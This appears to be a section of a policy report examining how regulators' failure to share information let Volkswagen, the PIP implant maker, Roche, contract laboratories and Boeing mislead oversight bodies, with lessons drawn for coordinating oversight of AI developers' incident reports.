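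### Volkswagen told its regulators the same story

In the well-documented case of its diesel cars, Volkswagen withheld a fact from everyone. To sell a car throughout the United States, the company needed one certificate from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and another from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Between 2009 and 2015, the Volkswagen group sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. US law calls such software a *defeat device*.

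The company admitted the details in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017. One Volkswagen office in Michigan prepared the applications to both the EPA and CARB. Employees described the emissions technology at length to staff at both agencies but did not disclose that the engine could not meet the limits without the software. Volkswagen also told the customs service, through a label on each engine, that the cars complied. Three public bodies therefore held the same false account, and an official who compared their files would have found no discrepancy.

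The contrary measurement came from a non-governmental organisation, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which paid West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit for nitrogen oxides over five test routes, and another 5 to 20 times. Both were Volkswagens. The third car met the limit on most routes. When CARB's laboratory ran the two Volkswagens through the official test cycle, they emitted about half the limit or less. The road tests had started with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, so starting conditions could not explain the excess.

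The study was cheap and depended partly on luck. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, put the award at about $69,387 and wrote that serendipity had "played a major role". The agencies acknowledged in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* that they uncovered the software only after this independent work had raised questions.

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and on 1 October employees gave CARB false reasons for the discrepancy, such as driving patterns and technical issues. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2015) describes what followed. In December 2014 the company began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars and proposed a recalibration as the fix. CARB tested the fix between May and July 2015,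 found limited improvement and sent the results to the EPA as well as Volkswagen. In August the two agencies refused to certify the 2016 models until the company explained the emissions.

On 19 August a Volkswagen employee told CARB, against his supervisors' instructions, that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on the test bench than on the road. The company formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, nearly sixteen months after the university published its results. Cooperation between the EPA and CARB mattered a good deal at this stage because Volkswagen could not satisfy one agency while stalling the other, though that cooperation had played no part in discovering the discrepancy. The company later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil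 penalties.

The West Virginia results concerned Volkswagen's 2.0-litre engine, and CARB seems to have had no comparable measurement for the 3.0-litre diesels developed by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In January 2015 CARB said it would not approve the 2016 models with the larger engines until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem as the 2.0-litre engine. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. Audi's account stood until the agencies began testing for defeat devices that autumn. On 2 November Volkswagen was still denying that the larger engines contained any forbidden software, but on 19 November Audi admitted to at least three undisclosed emission control devices and conceded that one of them was a defeat device.

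A company's representatives can also give a partial account without knowing it. Horn (2015), then the head of Volkswagen's American business, testified that in spring 2014 he heard only of a possible non-compliance that the company could remedy. He also acknowledged hearing at the time that the agencies could test for defeat devices. If his testimony is accurate, a regulator who interviewed him that summer would have received a sincere but misleading answer.

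### What European authorities already knew

*Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) sets out the findings of a European Parliament committee. The European Commission and the responsible national authorities had known from measurements since at least 2004–05, about a decade before the scandal, that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission's own science body, the Joint Research Centre, had confirmed this repeatedly since 2010–11. Officials generally blamed an unrealistic laboratory test and carmakers' practice of tuning cars to pass it, and few suspected illegal software.

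No authority in the EU searched for defeat devices before September 2015, although Commission staff had seen possible signs of them. On 30 April 2012 the Joint Research Centre e-mailed colleagues in the Commission about a diesel car that met the limits only when the temperature was between 20 and 30 °C. An official in the department responsible for industry replied that this was a clear case of "hard" cycle beating, meaning that the manufacturer had designed the car around the test. The department's director and director-general at the time told the inquiry that nobody had informed them of the exchange. Nobody acted on a 2013 report in which the centre discussed the possible use of defeat devices. On 31 March 2014 a Commission working group in Brussels saw the preliminary results of the ICCT's study, six weeks before the university published its report.

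The Commission said it had not acted because it had no indication of defeat devices. Gieseke and Gerbrandy rejected this, partly because the correspondence did contain indications, and added that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought". They classed the failure to follow up as maladministration.

The national authorities were also poorly placed to compare what carmakers had told them. Each of the EU's 28 member states could approve a car for sale in all the others, and the European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) criticises the lack of an effective system for exchanging information among them. According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, no clear and effective system stopped a manufacturer from taking an application rejected in one country to another. Authorities had to notify the Commission of a rejection, but the law did not make clear what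 the Commission should do next.

### When does a gap prove a breach?

The discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions was similar in Europe and the United States, but it led to a proven violation much faster in the United States, largely because of what the law required carmakers to disclose. An American application had to describe and justify every *auxiliary emission control device*, a design element that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. CARB (2015) used this rule against the 3.0-litre cars, writing to Volkswagen that the applications had neither described nor justified a defeat device, so no valid certificate covered any vehicle that contained one. The omission was itself a breach, so CARB did not have to establish who had decided on it or why.

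EU law also banned defeat devices, but until April 2016 it did not require manufacturers of ordinary cars to disclose their emission strategies, and no approval authority asked for them. The law also allowed exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage. After the scandal broke, seven governments tested more cars and confirmed the large discrepancies, but in most cases they accepted the manufacturers' explanation that the settings protected the engine. Germany's authority alleged that some Fiat Chrysler vehicles had a prohibited device, but the Italian authorities that had approved those vehicles disagreed. Gieseke and Gerbrandy trace Volkswagen's confession to the EPA's demand that the company justify its emission strategies, a demand that European authorities could have made but did not.

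Road results alone would not have proved illegality in the United States either. The third car in the West Virginia study exceeded the limit about tenfold on a hilly rural route but otherwise met it. Thompson and colleagues offered the periodic cleaning of one Volkswagen's soot filter as an explanation for part of its excess emissions, and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles they tested.

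A gap between two oversight bodies' files proves that an AI developer violated a reporting duty only if a rule required the developer to give the fact to the body that lacks it, the developer knew the fact, and the deadline has passed. The Hugging Face breach does not meet the first condition because California's law did not require a report.

Differences between a developer's reports to different American states should be more revealing from the start of 2027, when three states will apply the same definition of a critical safety incident. If New York then has a report of an incident and California has received nothing 15 days after the developer discovered it, the developer will have difficulty giving an innocent explanation. It could still say that it reported to New York out of caution and that the event met neither state's definition.

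## Has sharing caught drug and device makers?

Medicines agencies have shared information about manufacturers for decades, with mixed results. In the best-known cases, inspectors found misconduct at a factory or laboratory, and officials rarely discovered it by comparing their files with a foreign agency's. Sharing then determined how many other countries acted on the discovery. Where sharing failed, a warning could go unused for years, as happened with a French maker of breast implants.

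### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants in 71 countries. In March 2010, inspectors from Afssaps, then France's agency for health products, found that the company was using a different gel from the one it had declared. Most of the implants it had made since 2001 contained the undeclared gel, according to Afssaps (2010). The agency ordered them off the market on 29 March.

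The FDA had inspected the same company ten years earlier. PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, where the FDA had begun to demand full approval instead of proof that a product was equivalent to one already on sale. An FDA inspector visited in May 2000, and the agency sent PIP a warning letter in June. Yukhananov reported for Reuters that the FDA called the implants "adulterated" in the letter and cited at least 11 deviations from good manufacturing practice.

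The French health authorities "knew nothing" about the letter at the time, according to a footnote in the chronology of Afssaps' *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2012), which the agency and the health ministry compiled from their archives. An FDA spokeswoman told reporters that the letter had been public in 2000 but that she could not confirm whether anyone had shared information with France (Medical Xpress, *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000*, 2011). Howe's review for the British government, *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) silicone breast implants* (2012), does not settle what France knew, but it establishes that the UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), received no foreign data or warnings about PIP's silicone implants before 2010.

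The letter would have been useful to France almost at once. In December 2000, Afssaps suspended PIP's silicone implants because the company had not supplied enough data on leakage and how the body would tolerate the gel. It lifted the suspension in April 2001, after PIP sent more test reports and promised a clinical study. During those months, French officials were deciding how far to rely on the company's documents without knowing that American inspectors had just found serious faults in its factory.

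PIP then told the French regulator, Afssaps, in a fax of 26 September 2001 that it had not obtained US approval for its saline implants because its studies would not finish until June 2002. It did not mention the FDA's inspection or warning letter. This was selective disclosure, and an official who had read the FDA's letter could have recognised it immediately. The fax may also explain why accounts of the affair differ. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Afssaps had failed to take account of signals from the FDA, which had refused approval in 2000. Afssaps did know by late 2001 that PIP lacked US approval, but it had only the company's explanation of why.

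The letter could not have directly exposed the wrong gel, because it concerned saline implants, a different product line. But it could have strengthened doubts that other officials already had. In June 2001 Afssaps inspected PIP and found that the company had mixed the two components of its silicone gel in the wrong proportions in one batch. In August the Australian regulator complained to Afssaps about PIP's poor answers and suspected a problem in its quality system. With the American findings, Afssaps would have had three separate grounds for concern in fifteen months. It accepted PIP's answers to the findings of its June inspection and did not inspect the company again until 2010.

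Afssaps doubts that another inspection would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. But it was judging its own conduct, and the 2010 inspection, which Howe describes as unannounced, did uncover the fraud. The 2010 inspectors did, however, have much more information than their predecessors. Surgeons were reporting more ruptures, an agency expert had passed on a tip-off, and PIP's managers had given inconsistent answers at a meeting in late 2009. Afssaps' *Situation Update of the Controls Regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse Company* (2012) acknowledges that one surgeon had written repeatedly in 2008 and 2009 without getting a reply.

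Before 2010, several bodies each held a part of the evidence:

| Body | What it held | Who else knew |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Findings of its May 2000 inspection | Anyone who read the public letter; not the French authorities |
| Afssaps | Findings of its June 2001 inspection; French incident reports | Australia heard the inspection's conclusions |
| Australian regulator | Unsatisfactory answers from PIP in 2001 | Afssaps |
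| TÜV Rheinland, the private German body that certified the implants | Reports of its yearly audits | PIP; not Afssaps |
| MHRA | 269 British incident reports, 2001–2009, of which 240 were ruptures | PIP; Germany and TÜV heard a complaint about PIP's reporting |
| PIP | Incident data from every country | Each regulator saw what PIP chose to send it |

Howe points out that under European law only the manufacturer received all the international data on its device. The MHRA wrote to PIP more than 20 times between 2003 and March 2010 to ask for clearer information or express concern. PIP often answered with worldwide figures that made the ruptures look rare, and the MHRA had no foreign figures to check them against.

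The British agency, the MHRA, did once use an official channel to question PIP's conduct. In April 2007 it complained to the German authority that supervised TÜV about late and inadequate incident reports. TÜV raised the complaint during an audit, and in November the German authority passed back the answer that individual mistakes had caused the delays and that PIP's staff were competent. Howe considers it reasonable for the MHRA to have accepted this. But the explanation had come from PIP itself, and it looked like independent confirmation because it reached the MHRA through a certifier and a government agency.

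In early 2010 the MHRA and Afssaps were separately investigating PIP over related suspicions. The MHRA was again questioning the company about early ruptures. It sent its last query on 18 March, the final day of the French inspection, and learned of the French findings only after Afssaps had acted.

Pooling their incident reports would have given the regulators a larger sample, though perhaps not a decisive one. Health professionals sent Afssaps 41 reports about PIP implants in 2009, 29 of them about ruptures. The MHRA received 102 that year, 91 of them about ruptures. When European authorities compared their figures in December 2011, they found no disproportionate rupture rate outside France. Surgeons fail to report many ruptures, and some implants of every brand rupture eventually, so combining the reports would not by itself have shown that PIP's implants were unusual.

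Sharing worked poorly even after the discovery. Afssaps alerted authorities in Europe and beyond on 30 March 2010, but most EU countries had received no reports about PIP and did little. The FDA did not respond in 2010 and contacted Afssaps only after the affair became international news at the end of 2011. The information France sent was also less certain than it seemed. Afssaps had said that the wrong gel dated from 2001, so the MHRA told roughly 14 women with older implants that they were unaffected. When the MHRA asked for the evidence in January 2012, Afssaps replied that it had no definitive information about the earlier implants, and in March it told all EU authorities that it could not guarantee them. This meant that up to 7,000 more British women were potentially affected.

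### Tamiflu and the unassessed reports at Roche

Roche's influenza drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) shows how two agencies can work from different files on the same product. The FDA approved it in 1999 and the European Union in 2002, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Both agencies accepted that it shortened the illness but disagreed about whether it prevented complications, which mattered more to governments stockpiling it for a pandemic. The American label stated that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial infections. The European product information reported that about 9% of treated patients developed bronchitis and similar complications requiring antibiotics, compared with about 13% of those on placebo.

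Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, found that the FDA had a much fuller record of the Tamiflu trials than the EMA. The FDA generally requires complete trial reports and data on each patient. When the researchers asked the EMA for its reports, they received incomplete copies in 2011, and the EMA did not have the missing parts. Roche gave them the full reports in 2013. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and did not significantly reduce hospital admissions.

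A list of the documents each agency held would have shown the EMA that the FDA had more evidence. The conflict between the two labels was public for years and should have given someone a reason to ask for such a list. The shorter European file does not prove that Roche misled the EMA, since one regulator may accept less than another requires. It also does not fully explain the disagreement, because officials can read the same trial differently, particularly where the complications were loosely defined.

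In a separate case, the MHRA carried out a routine inspection of Roche's system for reporting side effects in January and February 2012, according to Chemistry World. Roche identified some 80,000 reports from a programme that helped American patients with insurance and the supply of their medicines. Nobody had assessed whether Roche should send them to EU authorities as suspected side effects. They included 15,161 reports of deaths, according to the European Medicines Agency (2012), which stressed that the patients' illnesses might have caused the deaths. Drug Discovery News adds that some of the reports dated back to 1997.

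This was a large gap, but comparing the agencies' files might not have exposed it, because the agencies had never received the reports. Roche held them in a commercial programme that was not meant for safety monitoring. The MHRA's inspectors found the reports because they could examine the company's own systems. The EMA then worked with the FDA and other authorities to assess the consequences and required Roche to evaluate every report.

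The consequences for patients were much smaller than one would expect from the numbers. The European Medicines Agency's *Infringement procedure against Roche* (2016) describes an inquiry into 19 medicines that began in October 2012 and issued its final report in July 2016. The additional data revealed no important new safety concerns and did not change the terms of the medicines' approval. The EMA left the decision about financial penalties to the European Commission. Roche's reporting failure was serious, but neither agency showed that the company had hidden a known danger.

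### GVK Biosciences and Semler

Sharing has worked best against fraud at contract laboratories that run *bioequivalence studies* for many manufacturers at once. In these studies, volunteers take a generic medicine and the original, and the laboratory measures whether both deliver the active substance to the blood at the same rate and in the same amount. If they do, a regulator can approve the generic without new trials to show that it works.

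In May 2014, ANSM, which had replaced Afssaps two years earlier, inspected a GVK Biosciences site in Hyderabad, India. The inspectors found that staff had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms, or heart traces, over at least five years. The traces were not the main measurement in a bioequivalence study, but the manipulation was so systematic, and involved so many employees, that the EMA could no longer rely on the site's other data.

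The EMA reviewed more than 1,000 medicines whose approval relied on studies at the site, counting each form and strength separately. Manufacturers had adequate data from other sources for more than 300. In January 2015 the EMA recommended suspending about 700 others, and in July the European Commission made the suspensions binding throughout the EU, with extra time for medicines that patients could not easily replace. The EMA had found no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. The FDA left its own approvals in place, so sharing a finding did not oblige another agency to reach the same decision.

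In the Semler case, findings passed in the other direction, from the United States to Europe. The FDA inspected Semler Research Center in Bangalore in the autumn of 2015 and found that staff had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples. In April 2016 it announced that it would not accept the company's studies and that manufacturers who had relied on them must repeat them elsewhere. The World Health Organization (WHO), which assesses medicines for purchase by international agencies, had inspected Semler twice in 2015 and published its own notice of concern that month. The EMA then opened a review, citing both sets of findings, and in July 2016 recommended suspending the nationally approved medicines that lacked other adequate data. The case affected far fewer European approvals than the GVK case had.

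The agencies would not have found the fraud in either case by comparing the dossiers they had received, because every agency that accepted a study from these laboratories held the same unreliable data, much as the EPA and California held the same false account from Volkswagen. The inspectors' findings contradicted that data, and sharing them greatly increased their value. The inspection in Hyderabad led regulators to re-examine approvals across a continent, most of them held by companies that had no part in the manipulation.

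This kind of sharing requires a record of which approvals depend on which laboratory. A warning about GVK would have been of little use to an agency that could not trace GVK's studies. AI developers also rely on outside testers and, under the White House accord, will soon rely on outside auditors. If one overseer found an auditor's work unreliable, the others could respond only if they knew which developers' assurances depended on that work.

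### How the agencies share confidential information

US law keeps much of what the FDA knows about a company secret, but since 1993 a federal regulation, 21 CFR 20.89, has allowed the agency to give confidential commercial information to foreign governments. A legal rule like this, which lets one public body pass protected information to another, is called an *information gateway*. The foreign agency must first show that it has the legal authority to keep the information secret and promise in writing not to release it without the company's permission or the FDA's confirmation that it is no longer confidential. The FDA must then determine, for example, that the company has consented or that disclosure would serve public health.

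This gateway did not cover trade secrets such as manufacturing processes unless the company agreed. The FDA therefore had to black out parts of its inspection reports before sending them abroad, and those could be the parts a foreign inspector most needed. In 2012 Congress removed much of this obstacle by allowing the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections with any foreign government that the agency has certified as able to protect them. The recipient must accept a *use limit*, a condition on what it may do with the information. In this case, it may use the information only for civil regulatory purposes.

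The FDA and the European authorities built their exchange on these powers. In 2003 the FDA, the European Commission and the EMA first signed confidentiality commitments covering medicines, and in 2010 they extended them indefinitely. A further commitment in August 2017 allowed the FDA to send EU regulators complete inspection reports, including trade secrets. Under these commitments the agencies promise to keep shared information secret but do not have to send any, so an official must still decide that a foreign colleague would want to know.

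Confidential channels matter most in cases like Semler's, where an agency has a serious finding that it is not ready to publish. About six months passed between the FDA's inspection and its announcement. The public record does not show what the FDA told European officials during that time, but the commitments already allowed it to tell them a good deal. For GVK, the most important links were within the EU, where a national agency's finding could lead to an EMA review and a Commission decision binding on every member state. The FDA has no comparable arrangement with European regulators, and each side makes its own decisions.

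The FDA's warning letter to PIP was public, so French officials could have read it without a confidential channel. France lacked an automatic alert, or an official whose job was to look for foreign warnings about French manufacturers. French officials had written to the FDA in January 1997 to ask about the status of one of PIP's saline implants, so they knew where to ask. A confidentiality commitment would have helped only if they had wanted the full inspection report behind the letter. The commitments of 2003 would not have covered that report, since they concerned medicines, and national authorities supervised medical devices in Europe. Afssaps later proposed that authorities should send their inspection findings to one another, and that manufacturers should have to report any foreign ban or restriction immediately.

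*Mutual recognition* goes further than exchanging reports, because each side accepts the other's inspections in place of its own. The United States and the EU agreed on this in 1998 for factories that make medicines, but did not put it into practice until a revised agreement took effect in November 2017. By July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all EU member states. The agreement covers compliance with good manufacturing practice, so it would not have covered PIP's implants or the bioequivalence studies at GVK and Semler. In 2014 the FDA, the EMA and several European agencies began a separate pilot to share findings from inspections of bioequivalence studies and to carry out some of those inspections jointly.

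Mutual recognition gives inspectors more time to visit factories that nobody has inspected. It also means fewer independent inspections of any one factory, and so fewer chances to find what an earlier inspection missed. The European rules on devices had a similar weakness. Once TÜV had certified PIP's implants, every EU country had to let them on the market, and when the MHRA had doubts, it relied on the certifier's assurance. An agency that accepts another's inspection therefore needs the full report, including any reservations, and the right to inspect for itself if something looks wrong.

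The FDA and the EMA also hold regular calls between specialists, called *clusters*, on subjects such as cancer medicines and medicines for children. Since 2014 a cluster on the safety of marketed medicines has met about once a month, with Canadian and Japanese officials taking part. In these meetings officials can mention a suspicion before it is strong enough for a formal alert. The British and French agencies had such suspicions about PIP in 2009. Howe recommended frequent teleconferences among Europe's device authorities and a single incident database open to all of them. For Tamiflu, a call between the reviewers could have established why the two labels differed and which trial reports the EMA lacked. The first commitments came a year after the European approval, but the disagreement lasted long after that, so for most of that time the agencies had the legal means to resolve it.

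## Has sharing caught aircraft makers?

Aviation authorities rely on each other's approvals at least as heavily as medicines agencies do. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an American airliner, authorities in other countries normally check part of its work and accept the rest. They did this for the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Officials within the FAA and in different countries held different and incomplete accounts of a critical piece of Boeing's software, and nobody put those accounts together until after a fatal crash.

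The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that it was pointing too high. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In both crashes, a faulty sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

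### What Boeing told the FAA

Three groups within the FAA needed to understand MCAS. Certification engineers judged whether the design met the safety rules, and test pilots flew the aircraft. The Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing wanted to limit that training to a computer-based course, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

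In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe the 737 MAX's MCAS software. One of them wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the older 737. It also agreed that a briefing for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) should match this description. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, approved the plan.

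The description was technically accurate, because MCAS was part of the Speed Trim system. Boeing told the committee that its employees had disclosed MCAS by name over many years to the FAA and to foreign regulators, and had expressly called it new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had given the FAA some information of this kind, but objected to the emphasis and to what Boeing left out.

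Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. The original version worked only at high speed and in unusual manoeuvres, and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the aircraft up or down, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Senior managers approved the change on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the AEG for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, saying that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The AEG official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

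Other FAA staff were in a position to know. Boeing planned for FAA pilots to try the redesigned software in a simulator in June 2016 and in the air in July, and it says that FAA personnel saw the expanded MCAS operate during certification flights. If so, one part of the agency had watched MCAS operate at low speed while another had been told by email that it operated far outside normal flying. Anyone who compared the email with the flight-test records would have found a direct conflict.

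The engineers' files would have helped less. In 2019 the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of the EU, Canada, China and Indonesia, to examine the certification with some of its own staff. They spent two weeks reviewing documents held by Boeing. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still described the earlier, narrower MCAS. The papers sent to the FAA would not have made its technical staff aware of which sensors the software used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA had heard of MCAS, but in fragments "delivered to disconnected groups". None of the FAA's 88 issue papers, which set out questions to settle before certification, was specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that a paper on it would probably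 have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the panel found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The panel's own wording about the regulators is more cautious. The panel describes outdated and scattered documents, and faults the FAA for too little involvement and too few experienced specialists. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the stabiliser's safety analysis for itself, but in December, three months before certifying the aircraft, it handed approval of that analysis to Boeing's delegated staff.

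| Recipient | What it learned about MCAS before certification | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| FAA certification engineers | Its name and purpose, usually as part of Speed Trim; some notice of the wider range | Updated plans and a full description in one place |
| FAA test pilots | Its operation at low speed, according to Boeing | Boeing's worst simulator result |
| AEG | That it worked only far outside normal flight | The redesign |
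| EASA | A briefing that Boeing planned to frame around Speed Trim; later notice of the wider range, according to Boeing | How much technical detail it received is unclear |
| Southwest Airlines | A description in a 2014 presentation | The redesign two years later |
| Most MAX pilots | Nothing | The system's existence |

One important test result stayed inside Boeing. In a simulator in 2012, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives prepared, reviewed or received copies of them, but Boeing could find no record of sending any to the FAA. Overseers could not have exposed this omission by comparing information, because none of them had the result. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told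 the committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know about the result or that the software relied on a single sensor.

A different comparison, between the 737 MAX and the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, might have alerted the FAA. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on the tanker. That version used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX's version had none of these safeguards, and an FAA engineer with descriptions of both would have had good reason to ask why.

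### How one account reached other countries

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs civil aviation, commits its members to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. The United States also has agreements with the EU and Canada. Under these, the authority accepting an American design studies it with the manufacturer's help, selects features that are new, unusual or critical to examine itself, and relies on the FAA's findings for the rest.

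Relying on the first authority's review saves much repeated testing, but it works badly when that authority has not recognised that a feature is new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing should have highlighted MCAS to the FAA as a new feature. Because the FAA gave it little attention, foreign authorities had less reason to single it out. They could also get the same description from the FAA's paperwork and from Boeing's own briefings, and take the second as confirmation of the first. PIP's explanation of its late incident reports reached British officials in a similar way, through a certifier and a German authority.

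EASA and Transport Canada both raised questions of their own before accepting the American certificate in 2017. EASA had noticed that the usual electric switches for adjusting the stabiliser might not be enough in some conditions, and that pilots might have to turn a wheel by hand. It accepted this partly because procedures and training would explain it, but Reuters reported in March 2019 that at least one large airline's flight manual did not list those situations. Canadian press reports in 2020 said Transport Canada had similarly approved the aircraft with questions about its anti-stall system still unanswered. Asking the right question is therefore not enough if the accepting authority doesn't check that the promised answer arrives.

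California would become similarly dependent if it accepted AI developers' federal incident reports instead of requiring its own, because it would miss anything those reports left out.

Once an aircraft is in service, Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention requires the country responsible for its design to send information needed for continued safety to the countries that have registered the aircraft. Those countries must in turn send back the mandatory safety information they issue. These duties are stronger than the FDA's confidentiality commitments, which allow sharing but do not require it. Airlines and pilots also file protected voluntary reports.

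On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on what pilots should do if the stabiliser moved by itself. Neither the directive nor the bulletin Boeing had sent airlines the day before mentioned MCAS, the software that made the procedure necessary. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked for more information. In December, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the estimate became public only a year later, when the House committee released it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later urged the FAA to share safety information with other countries after an accident to the maximum extent possible.

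An authority also cannot pass on what the manufacturer has not told it. By August 2017 Boeing knew that a cockpit alert, meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. An authorised representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and a year later gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. Boeing maintained that the fault did not reduce safety. The FAA's acting head wrote in 2019 that the alert had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design. The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had the fault, and a working alert might have shown the crew of an earlier flight on that aircraft that a sensor was wrong.

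Accident investigations gave foreign officials much better access. Under Annex 13 to the Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it may each appoint a representative. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in Indonesia's inquiry under this rule. Its specialist traced how the FAA had first kept approval of the MCAS documents for itself and then delegated it, and the Indonesian investigators included that work in their final report. Officials get this access only after a crash, and the participants may disagree. The NTSB and its French counterpart both published objections to Ethiopia's final report because they thought it paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

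### The criminal case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021) announced a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, specifically the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG). In January 2021 Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge later if the company kept the terms. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) lists a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of those who died.

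In its agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the AEG about how widely MCAS operated. The agreement also records that other Boeing employees had disclosed the wider range to the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards. Prosecutors counted this disclosure in Boeing's favour in deciding how to resolve the case, but they still charged the company with a conspiracy against the AEG, which it had left uninformed. According to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021), prosecutors also alleged that Boeing had left essential details out of its manuals and training materials.

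Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged. Boeing admitted that he discovered in a simulator in November 2016 that MCAS could activate at low speed, and that he did not correct what he had told the AEG. In January 2017 he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the tables that listed the differences between the two aircraft for pilots. The judge dismissed two of the six counts against him before trial, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of the other four, all for wire fraud. His lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. The verdict leaves open who, if anyone, deliberately deceived the AEG, but it does not undo Boeing's admission, since the jury decided only whether prosecutors had proved their case against Forkner.

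The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* describes an October 2022 order in which the judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the passengers' relatives had the rights of crime victims. He found that the 346 people would not have died but for the conspiracy, because a properly informed AEG would have required more training and pilots in Indonesia and Ethiopia would have received it too. This is the clearest official statement of how withholding information from one American office could cause harm abroad, although it rests on a judgement about how airlines and pilots would have responded.

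The Justice Department concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by not maintaining an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge O'Connor rejected the deal in December. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for more than $1.1 billion in payments and investments. O'Connor dismissed the case that November at the department's request, but made clear that he disagreed (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Boeing admitted the conspiracy but was never convicted of it.

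Civil courts have dealt with narrower questions. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died in a Boeing crash in Ethiopia, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that an appeals court stopped investors from suing as a class over alleged concealment of safety problems because they had not met the standard for a class action.

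### What the United States and Europe changed

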